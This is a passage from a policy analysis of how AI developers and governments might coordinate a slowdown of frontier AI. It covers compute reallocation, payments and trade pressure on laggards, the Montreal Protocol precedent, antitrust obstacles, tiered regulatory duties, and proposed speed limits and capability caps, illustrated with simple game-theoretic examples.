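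Computing power is easier to price. A slowdown frees chips that developers would have used for capability research, and they can use those chips to serve paying customers instead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical company that cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress expected once AI does AI research, by about a year.

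A company with a waiting list of customers would recover some of the cost of holding back by using its idle chips to serve them. A laggard with few customers could instead rent its idle chips to the leader, which would give it an income for as long as it held back. This arrangement is less likely to break down than a promise of cash, because the leader receives computing power every month. It would be riskier for the leader to subsidize the laggard's safety team with chips, since the laggard could move them to capability research. Larsen and Dean want an independent auditor to verify how each company uses its computing power, which would help with both arrangements.

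Selling chips gives the leader much less control than renting out computing power, because a buyer keeps the chips whatever it does next. The United States already used up some of this leverage in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he did not seem to have received anything in return.

### Pressing China with trade restrictions

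A threat can also bring C in. If C loses 1.5 by signing, it will sign if it faces a credible threat of losing 2 for refusing, and whoever makes the threat loses nothing if it works. A threat can succeed even at 8%, where the three developers together lose more from the pledge than they gain. Nobody would pay for such a pledge, so willingness to pay shows whether a deal is worthwhile, but a successful threat does not.

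*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal.

The diagnosis agrees with the race models, in which the laggard gives up its chance to overtake. The remedy has several weaknesses. China can retaliate, since it refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, according to a Lawfare article on export controls. American companies would also resist. According to another Lawfare article, almost half of Qualcomm's sales in 2025 went to companies headquartered in China, and the chief executives of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026. The threat isn't very believable when these executives are lobbying against it.

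Existing restrictions have also had limited results. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba built very capable models despite chip controls, and that Zhipu built its latest model with Huawei's chips. These objections concern trade pressure in general, and a threat tied to one clear demand might work better than an open-ended attempt to hold China back. But pressure could also make the Chinese government more afraid of losing the race, and in most of the models, greater fear of losing leads a laggard to gamble.

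The United States may be able to offer China better terms than permanent second place. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's and worth a lead of several years, while its research lead is only a few months. If so, the United States could let the research gap narrow and still be ahead. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* mentions shared AI research as a possible outcome of talks. Sharing research would be a payment in technology, and it could accompany a threat.

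### How the Montreal Protocol paid countries to join

Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol used payments and trade pressure together. Governments adopted the treaty in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. That required 11 ratifications from countries or blocs that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. China and India stayed out at first. They used little of these chemicals per person, but they expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for expensive substitutes.

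In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, financed by industrialized countries. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

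The fund also dealt with the distrust that undermines cash promises. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its production of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of the chemicals. The money would come in yearly installments that depended on verified cuts, so neither side could lose much more than one installment if the other cheated.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of chlorofluorocarbons per person a year also got a ten-year grace period. Industrialized countries eventually had to stop using these chemicals by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

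Trade measures penalized countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-member without its own chemical industry would lose its suppliers, and one with an industry would lose its foreign customers. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

All three tools would help with C, which loses 1.5 by signing. If a grace period reduced the cost of the practice from 3 to 2, C would lose only 0.5, which a fund could cover. A trade penalty of more than 0.5 would work in place of the fund. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* proposes a similar combination for poorer countries: a share of AI's economic gains, technology transfer, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

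In some ways the comparison makes AI pledges look easier to pay for than they are. The fund's first budget, $240 million, is about what Anthropic now takes in every day. No country saw refrigerants as a route to world dominance, and chemical companies in the rich countries had substitutes to sell. An inspector can also see whether a factory has closed and estimate what the closure cost, whereas the cost of delaying a model is mostly a guess about what the developer would have earned. A developer that expects compensation has an incentive to guess high.

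Compensation can encourage the behavior it is meant to stop. Under a carbon-credit scheme of the Kyoto Protocol, some factories appear to have made more of a refrigerant to be paid for destroying its by-product. A fund for trailing AI developers might similarly lead companies to start training large models so that they can be paid to stop.

### Can rivals legally pay each other to slow down?

In the United States, payments probably could not bring in the side that loses most without government help. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", but they treat some as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal pause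 among AI companies could fall into this category.

A payment would increase the legal risk. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one provider of bar exam courses had agreed to stay out of Georgia in return for $100 per student and a share of revenue from another provider. The Supreme Court found the agreement unlawful on its face. If A paid B to give up a line of models, a plaintiff's lawyer would surely cite the case.

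Safety may not be an adequate defense in an antitrust case. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to the public, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

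The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is organized. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with an auditor that can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pledge believable are also evidence of an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Stopping on its own is lawful, but Felstead notes that assisting would presumably require the other company's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement.

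The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, claiming that their public statements amounted to an illegal deal to slow down. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but a contract with payments would be much stronger evidence.

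AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The title indicates that the administration was not sympathetic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a slowdown needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognize genuine safety cooperation. Existing law may well be enough for shared tests and research findings, but it is much less likely to be enough for payments that keep a rival's product off the market.

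The government could help in several ways, some more protective than others. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). New guidelines could state when regulators would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but they would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

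Congress could go further by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual harm. The act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests allowing such agreements if they demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

A law that required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The same law could handle the payments. The government could collect 2 from A, give 0.5 to B and 1.5 to C, and take back either payment if the recipient broke the rules. No company would be paying a rival, and A could not stop paying once B had fallen behind. Such a law would work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it could not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek,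 and Congress seems unlikely to tax an American company to compensate a Chinese one.

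## Could different duties for leaders and laggards close the gap?

A law could also require more of some developers than of others. This might win over a reluctant developer without anyone paying it. The duties can depend on a developer's rank, its size or the power of its models, but each choice gives someone a reason to object.

The example with A, B and C shows how much depends on the design. A again leads B by 3 months, and B leads C by 9. In the table, the cap and the speed limit last a year and the other rules cause a single delay, after which everyone returns to full speed. Tied developers share the profits of the places they occupy. Gan's formula, with κ at 0.075, gives the chances of winning the later prize.

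| Rule | A's lead over B afterwards | B's lead over C afterwards | Yearly profits of A, B, C | Chance of the prize for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 9 months | 60, 25, 15 | 45%, 36%, 18% |
| Capability cap at A's present level | 0 | 0 | 33, 33, 33 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Equal speed limit | 3 | 9 | 60, 25, 15 | 45%, 36%, 18% |
| 5-month duty for A and B only | 3 | 4 | 60, 25, 15 | 42%, 33%, 25% |
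| 10-month duty for A and B only | 3 | C leads B by 1 | 60, 15, 25 | 38%, 30%, 32% |
| Duty scaled to profits, 5 months for A | 0.1 | 8.2 | 60, 25, 15 | 39%, 39%, 21% |

### Who objects to which rule

Under the capability cap, B catches up with A after 3 months, and C catches up with both after 12. A objects because it loses 27 a year. B gains, but it would gain more from a shorter cap, because A and B share the top two places and earn 42.5 a year each until C catches up, after which B earns only 33. B therefore has reason to campaign for a cap now and for its repeal before C catches up.

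A cap on models also doesn't stop A from buying chips or finding more efficient training methods, so A might jump ahead again on the day the cap ends.

Caps also face a safety objection. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead over trailing rivals before they can take costly precautions, and that if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this worry. In it, the leader can sustain a safety level of Δ/W, which is zero if the race restarts with everyone known to be tied. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, drawing level allows two firms to start pacing together. A cap seems safe only if another rule is ready to replace it.

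An equal speed limit avoids that problem by keeping every gap, which is why laggards object to it. If B was gaining a month on A every four months, a one-year limit would postpone the day it draws level by a year and cost it 35. A limit that lasts is even worse for laggards. At half speed, B needs 6 months to cover the distance it could have covered in 3. If the limit stayed in force until the end of the race, C would finish 24 months after A instead of 12, and its chance of the prize would fall from 18% to 9%. (This assumes that a month's head start is worth as much in a slow race as in a fast one, which may not be true.)

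The same complaint has a political version. Chinese experts described the American debate about slowing AI as a way to contain China, according to *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*.

A duty that applies only near the frontier exempts C. If the penalty is smaller than the 9 months between B and C, C can't pass anybody, but its chance of the later prize still rises from 18% to 25% at the expense of the other two. B has a stronger objection than A because C is its closest pursuer. A 13-month penalty would put C, which had skipped the practice, ahead of both. Several smaller duties could together have the same effect.

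A duty scaled to profits delays A by 5 months, B by about 2 and C by little more than 1. A stays ahead by two or three days but would lose first place if its delay exceeded about 5.1 months, so it objects. Scaling the duty to computing power would probably have a similar effect where the leader has the most chips. But a large company with mediocre models would bear a heavy duty even though it trails.

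The law could also give laggards more time, as the Montreal Protocol did with its grace period. This is safe for C. But if B got the extra time, it would lead A by 2 months until its own duty began, and by then it might have found a reason to ask for an extension.

### Where existing laws draw the line

Two laws already impose different duties on different developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must then assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

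California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, uses two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish certain information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish and follow a safety framework. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a requirement for "the largest AI companies".

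New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so they slow covered developers only a little. The boundary between covered and exempt developers would matter much more if a state attached a burdensome duty to it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape for years how California manages risks.

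California may soon add such a duty. In November 2026 the state's experts recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The baseline duties would apply to C, while the cap would probably affect A and B first. This division seems sensible, because trailing the frontier is a poor reason to skip cheap precautions.

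Any sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose halving a training run sets a developer back 2 months in capability, while the duty sets it back 5. A developer planning a run of up to 5.7 times the threshold would then lose less capability by shrinking the run to just below the threshold than by complying. Its model would be somewhat weaker, but the developer would take none of the precautions the duty requires.

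Better training methods have the same effect without anyone trying to avoid the law. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, a threshold becomes ten times too high in

1 / log₁₀(f) years.

With f at 3, this takes about two years. C, which trails A by 12 months, could match A's present model with a third of the computing power A used. The threshold might therefore miss C even after C's model became dangerous.

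The leader's models may already fall below California's compute threshold. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. If even one did, SB 53 still covers the company, but most of its 2026 models would not count as frontier models under the law. Europe's lower threshold presumably covers more of them.

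The revenue threshold is harder to avoid, since few companies would turn away customers to escape a reporting duty. But a well-funded startup with an excellent model and no sales would be exempt from the heavier duties. Legislators could instead define the frontier by test scores relative to the best model. A developer's duties would then change whenever a rival released a model, and A might have to reveal how strong its unreleased models were.

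### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule that covers only one kind of developer can make AI less safe even if everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this for a generalist company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine.

In the simplest version, the generalist brings the model to safety level b₀ and the specialist raises it to b₁. Customers pay for safety, so revenue equals b₁. The generalist gets a share δ of it. The payoffs are

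generalist: δb₁ − b₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation and with an equal split, each company contributes 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company's version of the product:

| Minimum safety level | Generalist contributes | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
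|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 hurts the specialist, even though the product was already at 0.5 without it. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever state the model arrives in, so it stops spending on safety, and the specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit. Without the rule, the generalist could not do this, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 to an unsafe model.

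With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one at or above the unregulated level never backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum just below the unregulated level will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They also find that suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and both payoffs. Each company would like to promise more effort if the other did, but neither can trust the other's promise without a law, so in this respect the rule serves the same purpose as a conditional pledge.

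The model doesn't show that exempting C would backfire. In it, one company passes its technology to partners to finish, whereas A, B and C are rivals. The model applies more directly to rules that regulate only the businesses that adapt other companies' AI models. A frontier-only duty instead regulates the developers that supply those models. In a numerical example with one generalist and three specialists, regulating only the generalist made all three products slightly safer.

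### The limits proposed in late 2026

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts the recent proposals by what they restrict into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and limits on the amount of progress at a time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. Each affects leaders and laggards differently, though none is meant to favor either group.

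Amodei wants Congress to adopt a speed limit that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

How this affects A and B depends on the meaning of "more capable". Suppose the rule covers only models that advance the whole industry's frontier. A finishes a new model and waits 90 days. B reaches the same level 3 months later and doesn't have to wait, because its model doesn't advance the frontier. Both then start using models at that level for research at about the same time, so A's 3-month lead no longer gives it better research tools. With a 14-day wait, A keeps about two and a half months of its lead. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous best, A and B would both wait and the gap wouldn't change.

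Lifland supports waiting periods but estimates that they would cause only short delays. The table gives the median delays from the AI Futures Project's modeling. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
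| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

The project also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Even so, a leader can apparently announce a delay of several weeks and lose only a few days of its lead.

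Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Even over six more generations of models, 14 days each would add only 84 days.

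Lifland and colleagues had proposed a stricter version in August, under which companies could use only models at least 9 months old for AI research. This rule preserves the gaps, because C would have to use old models too. But they describe it as a way to cap the capability companies may use for research, and a direct cap would restrict laggards much less. If nobody could use a model better than the best one of 9 months ago, the cap would hardly affect C, whose newest model is only as good as A's was 12 months ago. B could use its own model from 6 months ago, and all three would do research with tools of similar quality.

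How a limit on computing power affects a company depends on its customers. Larsen and Dean would let every company use at most 15% of its computing power for capability research, so the company with the most chips could still do the most research. A stricter option from Lifland and colleagues reserves 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. A laggard without enough customers to use the 70% would have to rent out chips or leave them idle. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's computing power from research to serving customers, and that cynics might think this suits a company better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

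OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a capability cap. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training) and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Amodei has proposed similar thresholds, although one might expect the suggestion to come from a company in second place, since such limits would hold back the leader first.

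In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss figures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable, even though this is the training that a pledge against scheming would restrict.

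Caps that lift when a company proves its model safe also risk slowing companies too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares them to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Westover also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would approve weak arguments under pressure. A speed limit starts slowing companies earlier and doesn't require anyone to know where the danger begins. That makes it the safer choice for now, although it is also the rule that laggards have most reason to resist.

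### Does the lead over China limit an American slowdown?

A domestic rule leaves Chinese developers free to continue, so it resembles a frontier-only duty in which C is a foreign laggard. Lifland criticizes Amodei mainly over this limit. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an international agreement.

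Estimates of American companies' lead differ, but none is close to many years. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months. Under Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, they could then slow down by up to nine months.

This calculation ignores differences in speed. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. A company with that advantage could run at just over half speed and still keep up.

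Suppose the United States, at full speed, is 12 months from a dangerous capability. China would need 1.9 × 12, or about 23 months, to cover the same distance, plus the nine months it is behind, so it would get there in month 32. The United States could therefore delay by up to 20 months and still get there first, provided that China did not speed up or copy American work. That is more than twice its nine-month lead but well short of many years, so Lifland's criticism still holds.

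Parrack also argues that pacing may add little delay because accidents cause delays too, and OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them. Mowshowitz agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. These are good arguments for starting a slowdown without China, but they don't show that the United States could finish one alone if safety takes as long as Lifland expects.

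### A lighter duty for developers that are behind

None of these proposals appears to give a developer a lighter duty simply because it is behind, though some would do so indirectly. Under the most ambitious option from Lifland and colleagues, outside assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk, for example 1% existential risk per company per month, so a laggard with less dangerous models could move faster. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and it is lenient, since three companies at the limit would together run a risk of about 30% in a year.

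A graduated duty could help laggards without a sharp threshold. Developers stay in the same order as long as the delay it imposes shrinks by less than one month for each month a developer is behind the leader. Suppose the leader is delayed by 5 months, and the delay is half a month shorter for every month behind. A is then delayed by 5 months, B by 3.5 and C not at all. A's lead over B shrinks from 3 months to 1.5, and B's lead over C shrinks from 9 months to 5.5. Nobody gains by falling back on purpose, because losing a month shortens the delay by only half a month.

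This still doesn't help B, which gains on A but loses some of its lead over C. By Gan's formula, B's chance of the prize stays at 36%, while A's falls from 45% to 40% and C's rises from 18% to 24%. The discount goes mostly to C, whose signature A doesn't need.

If B alone gets the discount, and A and C are both delayed by 5 months, B's chance rises to 39% and A's falls only to 43%. A stays in first place by about six weeks. A concedes little to get the one signature it needs, and no money changes hands. But the regulator would have to decide which company is second, and each company would have a reason to claim that place and could presumably find a test to support its claim.
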